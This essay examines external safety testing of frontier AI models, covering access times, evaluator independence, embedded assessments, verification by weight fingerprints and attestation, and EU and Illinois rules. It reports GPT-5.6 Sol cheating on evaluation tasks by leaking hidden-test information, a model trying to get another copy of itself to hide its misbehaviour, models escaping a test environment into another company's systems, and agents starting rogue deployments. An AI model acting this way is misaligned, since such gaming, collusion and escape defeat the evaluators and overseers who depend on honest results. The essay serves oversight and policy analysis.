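Researchers studying a released model can vary its harness and budget freely, but evaluators testing a model before release work with the version the developer supplies, for as long as the developer allows. Developers publish some of these conditions in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and evaluators publish others.

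miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists the published access times and quotes the system cards behind them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the list, and a person spot-checked and corrected it. The table adds newer models from METR (2026) and from the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | Evaluator | What the evaluator received | Testing time | Developer's say over the text, if known |
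|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | First checkpoint four weeks before release | 3 weeks | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | An early snapshot | Under a week | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | First checkpoint on 4 November | 2 weeks | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | Pre-release access | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | Pre-release access | 3 working days | – |
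| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints | Under 12 days | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints, biology filters off in some versions | 8 days | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw reasoning | – | Review and approval |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | Access through an API | 10 working days | Review and editing, with METR's sign-off |
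| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | METR | An early version, stronger at AI research than the released one | – | – |

The testing periods show no steady trend and may not be typical, because many developers don't publish theirs. All the periods in the table are shorter than the 20 working days that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most serious risks. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is about enough for AISI's quickest round of automated tests.

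A fixed set of automated tasks can run in a few days, but finding out why a model failed them, or building a harness in which it would succeed, takes longer. A short testing window therefore tends to lower scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and lower scores make release easier. A launch date chosen for commercial reasons has the same effect, even if the developer does not intend it.

### When an evaluator declines to give a verdict

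Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to the system card passage that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected the experiments it wanted would take significant time to develop, and decided not to provide a formal assessment at that stage.

Apollo's decision not to assess the model seems better than hurriedly running only its existing tests and reporting no problem, which might have reassured readers more than the result justified. Because Anthropic disclosed the decision, readers could see that a specialist had looked at the model and reached no conclusion. But the model still went on sale less than two weeks after Apollo first saw it, so declining to assess a model does not by itself give an evaluator more time.

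### Which version, and which claim

Unusually, the version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model", according to a description that thezvi quotes. Such a version is useful for testing dangerous capabilities, just as a worst-case car is useful for testing emissions. This early version would be a poor sample for testing honesty or resistance to misuse, because later training can change those traits separately from capabilities.

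A developer can also make an outside test appear to cover more than it did. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to speed up the training of a small language model. It wanted to learn whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, or whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR stated that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

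In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and added that external testing had produced consistent findings. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only this summary could easily believe that outsiders had checked for such a doubling. METR had mainly tested what the model could do through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model on the developer's computers.

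### GPT-5.6 Sol: one model and three estimates

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its main measurement failed even though OpenAI had supplied nearly everything an outside tester usually asks for. METR received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version through an API, and could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up its Codex harness and updated its answers to METR's questionnaire about risk.

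METR was estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working hours, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

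METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

A hypothetical example shows how a scoring rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 60 per cent if the evaluator leaves out the five tasks with cheating, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent, so the first rule puts it below 50 hours and the other two put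 it above.

Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has an upper limit equivalent to more than five years of full-time work. METR also believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced a different spread of estimates.

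METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. They may well be right, but they rely more on the developer's own results than a reader would expect from an external evaluation.

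OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt behaviour. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that distinguishing a better-behaved model from a stealthier one requires deep access to the developer's systems, which conventional pre-release testing does not provide. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a comparison with pre-release checkpoints as part of Apollo's own tests of the model for deception and sabotage. This comparison can show how such behaviour changes during training, but not how well the company's monitoring works.

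METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR says both sides informally understood that the review was for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR's statement that OpenAI did not abuse this right is believable, but if OpenAI had blocked a conclusion, the same agreement might have prevented METR from explaining what was missing.

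### Four companies' internal models

Tests tied to a product launch miss the models that a company uses only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that covered these as well. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but not one hard to shut down.

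METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public text, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

This gave METR more editorial independence than it had with GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later. Companies in the pilot also could not choose which product to submit, although METR still had to rely on each company to identify its most capable model. But the companies could still influence what the public saw in other ways.

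A company could leave at any time before it approved the release of its information, and METR would not reveal that the company had taken part. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether four companies started or five, so a company with bad results is under less pressure to stay.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. Companies removed some interesting details that supported the main claims, and METR did not note each removal.

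METR also described how its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its conclusions.

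Leaving out unsupported claims is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons makes the report less useful to a government or customer that might want to know which of the four companies had the weakest controls. Only METR and the companies have seen what METR left out, so outsiders cannot tell how much the omissions affected the report.

The pressure resembles that on Gujarat's auditors, who depended on factories for their next job. METR says it does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it does accept access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research. If a developer stopped cooperating, METR could lose access to unreleased models that its work requires. However, METR has criticised its partners in public. In May 2026, it found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). Among other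 problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and overly coarse questions.

### Tests without the developer

METR can avoid this dependence when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files. METR lists 15 model evaluations and marks 12 as partnerships and three as having no company involvement. Those three, all from the first half of 2025, covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The US government has also tested open-weight Chinese models.

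The evaluator in such a test chooses the version, can keep it indefinitely and publishes without anybody's permission. If a scoring rule proves doubtful, the evaluator can rerun the tasks a year later on the same file. It can also try to train away the refusals to produce its own reduced-safeguard model, instead of trusting the developer to have removed them properly. Other researchers can repeat the work, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol.

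An evaluator that tests a downloaded model cannot give early warning, because the model is already public when testing begins. If the evaluator finds a dangerous ability, nobody can recall the copies. Without the developer's advice on the harness, the evaluator may also underestimate an unfamiliar model. It learns nothing about incidents inside the company or about stronger, unreleased models. The downloaded model may also differ from the service the developer runs for customers, which has its own filters and instructions.

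A test run without the developer may not be neutral either. A government that tests a rival country's models has an interest in the result, as a drug company does in a trial of a competitor's drug. But if the model's weights are open, the developer or anyone else can rerun the test and contest the findings.

Evaluators can also test closed models without the developer's help by using ordinary customer accounts. These accounts have safeguards and limits and hide the model's reasoning, so they are better suited to comparing products than to searching for the strongest dangerous capability.

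### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. Regulators already place inspectors inside banks, nuclear plants and meat factories.

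Unlike a conventional test of a model, an embedded assessment can cover how the company uses it. An AI agent that writes code inside a developer may have passwords, permissions and a monitoring system. The developer could copy that environment for outside evaluators, but they would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, which changes constantly. Evaluators on site can inspect the original, ask the engineers who run it, and notice when a document doesn't match what they see. Working on the company's devices also reduces the risk that someone steals the evaluators' passwords and uses them to reach the model.

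The first two embedded engagements were small, and both revealed weaknesses. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In July and August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

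The second team spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially gave the three researchers two days and later invited them back twice. Charnock and colleagues report that the team could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The team asked for a more complete set of transcripts because the first set had gaps. The researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More access is therefore of limited use if evaluators lack the time or staff to read what they receive.

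Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer should give evaluators any further information they request or explain its specific reason for refusing. It should be able to redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators should say whether redactions matter to their conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body.

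Developers' main objection is that outsiders may carry secrets to a competitor, perhaps unintentionally. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, logging what they look at, and requiring a waiting period before they can join a rival. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they have supervised. A developer's own staff may be free to move to a competitor at once, so an evaluator bound by a waiting period could pose less risk than they do.

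Developers may also fear that an assessment will uncover something embarrassing or legally damaging. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers largely have to accept this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. These would reassure developers, but unless evaluators could announce the withdrawal, they would again allow a developer to leave silently, as in METR's pilot.

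### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Both companies' chief executives promised embedded assessments in September 2026. The terms that followed differ considerably between the companies and between assessors at the same company. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six, ongoing | Six, for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
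| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Free discussion only with staff on a pre-approved list | OpenAI decides on each further request |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

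Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. Only METR has employee-level access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the conclusions of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. Readers told that an independent body has reviewed an Anthropic report therefore need to know which tier the body was in.

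Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to a person familiar with the talks, Anthropic became more open as they went on. Public attention may have helped, but one anonymous source is not enough to establish that.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI listed four areas for assessment and seven principles, including that it should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly allow this because publicising an unrepaired fault helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the fault is in a company's conduct, since there may be nothing for an attacker to exploit.

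In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, and the AI research laboratories Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems.

Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or their developers' control over them. It will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

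Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Transluce plans to publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

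Goodfire's role is the least like an evaluator's. It will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and publish some of what it learns. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Limiting the work to one run could let OpenAI pick a flattering example, but specifying the largest run leaves little room for that. The agreement would be much weaker if it covered "a representative run" and OpenAI decided which run qualified.

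### Who can talk to the assessors

Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over conversations between its employees and outside assessors. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR, whose story the station carried, that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor could read Slack, where staff message each other.

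Suppose 100 people work on a system and five of them know about a fault. An assessor who interviewed 20 of the 100 at random would have a 68 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chose the interviewees and knew who the five were, it could reduce that chance to zero by leaving them off the list, even if everyone interviewed answered honestly. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but letting assessors choose some interviewees at random would prevent it.

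OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Assessors can also ask the company to confirm in writing what they learn informally. thezvi quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

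The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. But it gives the most protection to claims that only one person can support, and serious problems often first come to light through such claims. Employees may be cautious anyway. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the new terms as a retreat from the company's September promise of employee-like access.

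Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what investigators examine. thezvi calls the four projects valuable but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

### What METR learned about Anthropic, and what it could publish

Anthropic arranged METR's study of research at the company separately from the embedded programme. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR worked without payment for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, analysing internal data and interviewing staff.

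The main result is that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on an index combining many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI itself. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study covered three recent unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which a test of products on sale could not have included.

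The index is Anthropic's version of one from Epoch AI, and Anthropic supplied the scores of its unreleased models. The confidence interval covers noise in the data METR received, but not the possibility that other data would have led to a different result. Staff who used the most capable internal model also reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a weak staff survey. The index is better evidence and gives a much smaller figure, which suggests that individual productivity does not translate directly into faster progress.

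Access to Anthropic's internal records allowed METR to disagree with the company on two points. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it judged that the public report understated how much work inside the company had accelerated. METR could not have reached either conclusion from its five tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 alone, because both depend on the pace of that work.

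METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

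Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he added that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it and so worsen the risks that worry METR.

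The argument is plausible, and the redactions do not seem to have served mainly to hide bad news, since METR published an unwelcome conclusion. But they prevent a reader who doubts the figure of 1.9 from examining most of the evidence that METR found persuasive. METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so the reader has to trust METR's judgement.

### Selection after the door opens

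Inside access gives the developer less control over which version evaluators test. A developer would find it hard to pass off an unusual checkpoint as typical to a team that can see the training records and the models its engineers use every day. The developer's control then lies mostly in deciding which team comes in, which systems and people the team sees, and which evidence can be released.

This is usually a good exchange for the public, because evaluators can describe a limit on their scope more easily than they can detect a specially prepared model, or "golden sample". A golden sample works only if the evaluator doesn't know about it. METR knew exactly what Anthropic had redacted, so it could report how much the redactions mattered. The exchange is worse if the agreement also hides the limits, as METR's pilot did by letting companies leave silently.

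Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its terms bar it from publishing results about such models. If it finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but badly on the internal one, it can publish only the finding about released models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them. The public would have to infer the problem from OpenAI's later behaviour.

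Developers still choose the evaluator in all of these arrangements, whereas random assignment removed that choice in Gujarat. METR and Transluce take no money from the developers they assess, but Anthropic and OpenAI can still decline to renew an arrangement. The closest equivalent to a backcheck would be for a second team, chosen by someone other than the developer, to review a random part of the first team's unredacted evidence. The second team could publish a judgement on whether the evidence supports the first team's conclusions without disclosing confidential information.

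## Linking a test result to the AI model people use: technical checks and rules

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the old one in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, labels the two versions "July" and "August". METR's June evaluation presumably describes the July version, since METR had the final checkpoint. A ChatGPT user who looked up that evaluation after the update would have been reading about a different model with the same name.

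Versions of a model that share a name can differ a lot. The card compares GPT-5.5 Instant with its May and June updates on difficult requests involving gore. The share of acceptable answers was 60 per cent for the original, 80 per cent after the May update and 83 per cent after the June update, so a test of the original would have understated the June version's score by 23 percentage points.

The set-up in OpenAI's own tests also differed from the product. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to reflect the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. It ran its tests for disallowed content without the filters that surround the model in ChatGPT. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90 per cent of the August version's answers were acceptable, compared with 97 per cent for the model it replaced. OpenAI saw no such decline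 in live trials and said it would investigate the difference.

A test result can stop describing a product if the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the system around them changes. Technical checks are much better at detecting changes to the weights than changes to the surrounding system.

### A fingerprint of the weights

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

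At the time of the test, the developer computes the fingerprint of the weights while the evaluator watches, and the evaluator prints it in the report. After release, an inspector computes the fingerprint of the file on the developer's servers. If the two fingerprints match, the files are identical. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes, so a computer that processes a gigabyte a second can compute their fingerprint in about 33 minutes. Nobody can learn anything useful about the weights from the fingerprint, so the developer can make it public.

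A matching fingerprint does not prove that customers are using the model in that file. An evaluator who works through an API never handles the file, so a developer could supply the fingerprint of one model and serve another. Recording the fingerprint is still worthwhile because it commits the developer to a precise claim that a regulator, an embedded evaluator or a whistleblower could later show to be false.

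The check can also be too strict. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits (quantisation) to make it cheaper to run. The rounded model may behave almost exactly like the original, but its fingerprint will be entirely different and won't show whether the change was trivial. The method works best for open-weight models, because outsiders can compute the fingerprint themselves.

### Attestation by the hardware

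Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, proposed running AI tests inside one. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer loads the weights into the sealed area, and the evaluator loads the test questions and scoring code. Neither can read what the other has loaded.
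2. The sealed area records fingerprints of the weights, the questions and the code, and runs the test.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprints and the score, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records.
4. After release, a customer's software asks the machine serving the model for a fresh signed statement. If the fingerprint of the weights matches the one in the test report, the customer is using the tested weights.

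Attestation provides something a plain fingerprint lacks, a statement from the machine that is answering. It also lets both sides keep their secrets. If the developer puts the filters and the standing instructions inside the sealed area, the statement can cover them too.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran typical benchmarks on the open-weight model Llama 3.1. A leading commercial model runs on many processors at once, and its developer would have to use sealed hardware both to run the test and to serve customers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include hardware attestation only in the most demanding of their four audit levels, and they considered that level infeasible in January.

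The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and trust that the developer, who has physical possession of the machine, has not tampered with it. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors take apart some of the hardware to look for tampering. A signed score shows only that a particular test gave a particular result. The signature is valid even if the developer submitted a golden sample or the evaluator used a poor harness.

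### Comparing the answers

An outsider who has neither the file nor special hardware can still compare a model's answers with those of a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to a reference copy and to a company's API. If the API serves the same model, one of its answers should resemble a reference answer about as closely as two reference answers resemble each other. The researchers measured this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy.

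Suppose an evaluator asks the tested model 100 times to call a coin toss, and it says "heads" 70 times. After release, the API says "heads" 55 times out of 100. The chances that two answers agree are:

- both from the tested model: 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58
- both from the API: 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505
- one from each: 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.52

The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.505 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.045. It would be zero if the proportions were equal. To check whether 0.045 could be due to chance, the evaluator randomly splits the 200 answers into two groups of 100 and recalculates the discrepancy, thousands of times. About 4 per cent of these splits give a discrepancy at least as large, so there is moderate evidence that the API is serving something different.

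Real answers are longer than one word, so Gao and colleagues scored how similar the strings of text were and combined the evidence from many prompts. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, their test had a median 77 per cent chance of detecting the kinds of alteration they tried. They then checked 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. These results describe the services only as they were then, and a difference does not mean that the answers were worse. But a test of Meta's weights would not have exactly described the model that customers of those 11 endpoints were using.

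Small changes are much harder to detect. In the coin example, an evaluator needs about 160 answers from each source for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of "heads" from 70 to 55 per cent. If the provider sends only one request in ten to the substitute, the overall share falls only to 68.5 per cent, and the evaluator needs about 15,000 answers from each source.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined evasions of this kind, including random substitution, quantisation and switching to the proper model when the provider recognises a benchmark. It found that tests based only on text were weak against subtle or adaptive cheating. Log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, gave stronger evidence, but providers often withhold them. With log-probabilities, an evaluator can see directly that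 the model gives "heads" a probability of 0.70, instead of estimating it from hundreds of answers.

With a closed model, the evaluator has to collect the reference answers during the pre-release test, because access to that version may end afterwards. It would make sense to save a few thousand answers to secret prompts for later comparison.

| Check | What it needs | What a match supports | What it can miss |
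|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Access to both files | The files are identical | Which file serves customers |
| Attestation | Sealed hardware for the test and the service | The machine answering has the tested weights | Tampering with the chip, or a bad test |
| Comparison of answers | Many answers from both versions | No large difference on the prompts used | Small, occasional or evasive changes |

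### What matching weights leave open

GPT-5.4 would have had the same fingerprint in both harnesses, even though its scores in them were so different, and Fable and Mythos would share a fingerprint despite their different safeguards. Comparing answers can detect a new filter or system prompt, because these change the answers, but it can't show whether the filter, the prompt or the weights caused the difference.

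The remedy for this part of the problem is mostly good record-keeping. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is made up of government bodies that study AI evaluation, and its ten members include the EU, Britain and the United States. Its *Best Practice*, issued in July 2026, advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact state of the test code, the prompt templates and the settings, and to state whether safeguards were on. It warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that faulty software can degrade a model in ways that an average score hides. It recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

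This advice is sensible, but the guidance covers automated tests of the model itself. It leaves out tests of safeguards and most of the problems specific to AI agents, the areas where the filters and the harness matter most. A companion post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), *What information should AI evaluators share?*, applies more widely. It asks evaluators to disclose the version, the settings, any system prompt and their relationship with the developer, in enough detail for others to repeat the test or judge whether it applies to their own use.

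### What the rules require

Three sets of rules deal with outside scrutiny of the most capable models:

| | Version | Access | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Includes the most advanced, least protected and most widely used | Includes the version with the fewest safeguards | At least 20 working days for most tests | No financial, operational or management dependence |
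| Article 92 of the EU's AI Act | Any general-purpose model the Commission investigates | APIs, other technical means and source code | Commission sets a deadline for giving access | Commission may appoint independent experts |
| Illinois SB 315 | None, because the audit is of the company | All materials reasonably necessary | Once a year | No financial interest either way, but the developer picks and pays |

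The EU Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) addresses the problem of several versions sharing one name. It generally uses "model" to mean all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, equivalent versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. If both the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were widely used, assessing only one would not be enough. In comparisons between models, however, "model" means a single version, so a developer can't combine the best features of several.

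Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, to its internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have the system prompt, relevant training data, past results, and enough computing and engineering help to find software faults or refusals that might artificially lower the scores. At least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests, which is longer than any published testing period for recent models.

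Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent outside evaluators. Developers must use such evaluators unless their model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty.

An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and if the developer does not control its conclusions. METR's agreement on GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI's staff the right to approve the text, which seems hard to reconcile with the spirit of this definition. However, the definition is about reaching conclusions, and it is arguable whether it also covers publishing them.

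The Code also bars developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without permission. This would help with the statistical comparison, because a developer that has never studied the prompts can't easily prepare special answers to them.

Developers must send the Commission's AI Office a report that describes the versions on the market, gives the system prompt and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples help a reader see what the test was like but are far too few to show that the tested and released models match, though the AI Office can ask for more.

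### The Commission's own tests

Article 92 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's summary of the article, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the law or to investigate large-scale risks. It can act on a warning from the Act's scientific panel, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Under the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, a request for access must include the reasons for it, the deadline for providing access and the possible fines.

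A 2026 regulation by the European Commission sets out procedures for evaluations in which the developer does not choose the evaluator, unlike in most AI evaluations so far. Depending on how much access the Commission gets, the developer may also lose the choice of which version is tested. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that a draft would allow inspection of source code, weights and the computers that host the model. An inspector with that access could compute the fingerprint of the file in use and compare it with the one from the original test. With API access alone, the Commission could only compare answers, as any other user can.

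### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, an AI safety law that requires audits, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

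The auditor checks whether the company's internal controls work and whether it has met its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework. The law does not require the auditor to test a model. A developer could therefore get a good report by carefully following a weak framework. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) notes that New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but that it was removed in later negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

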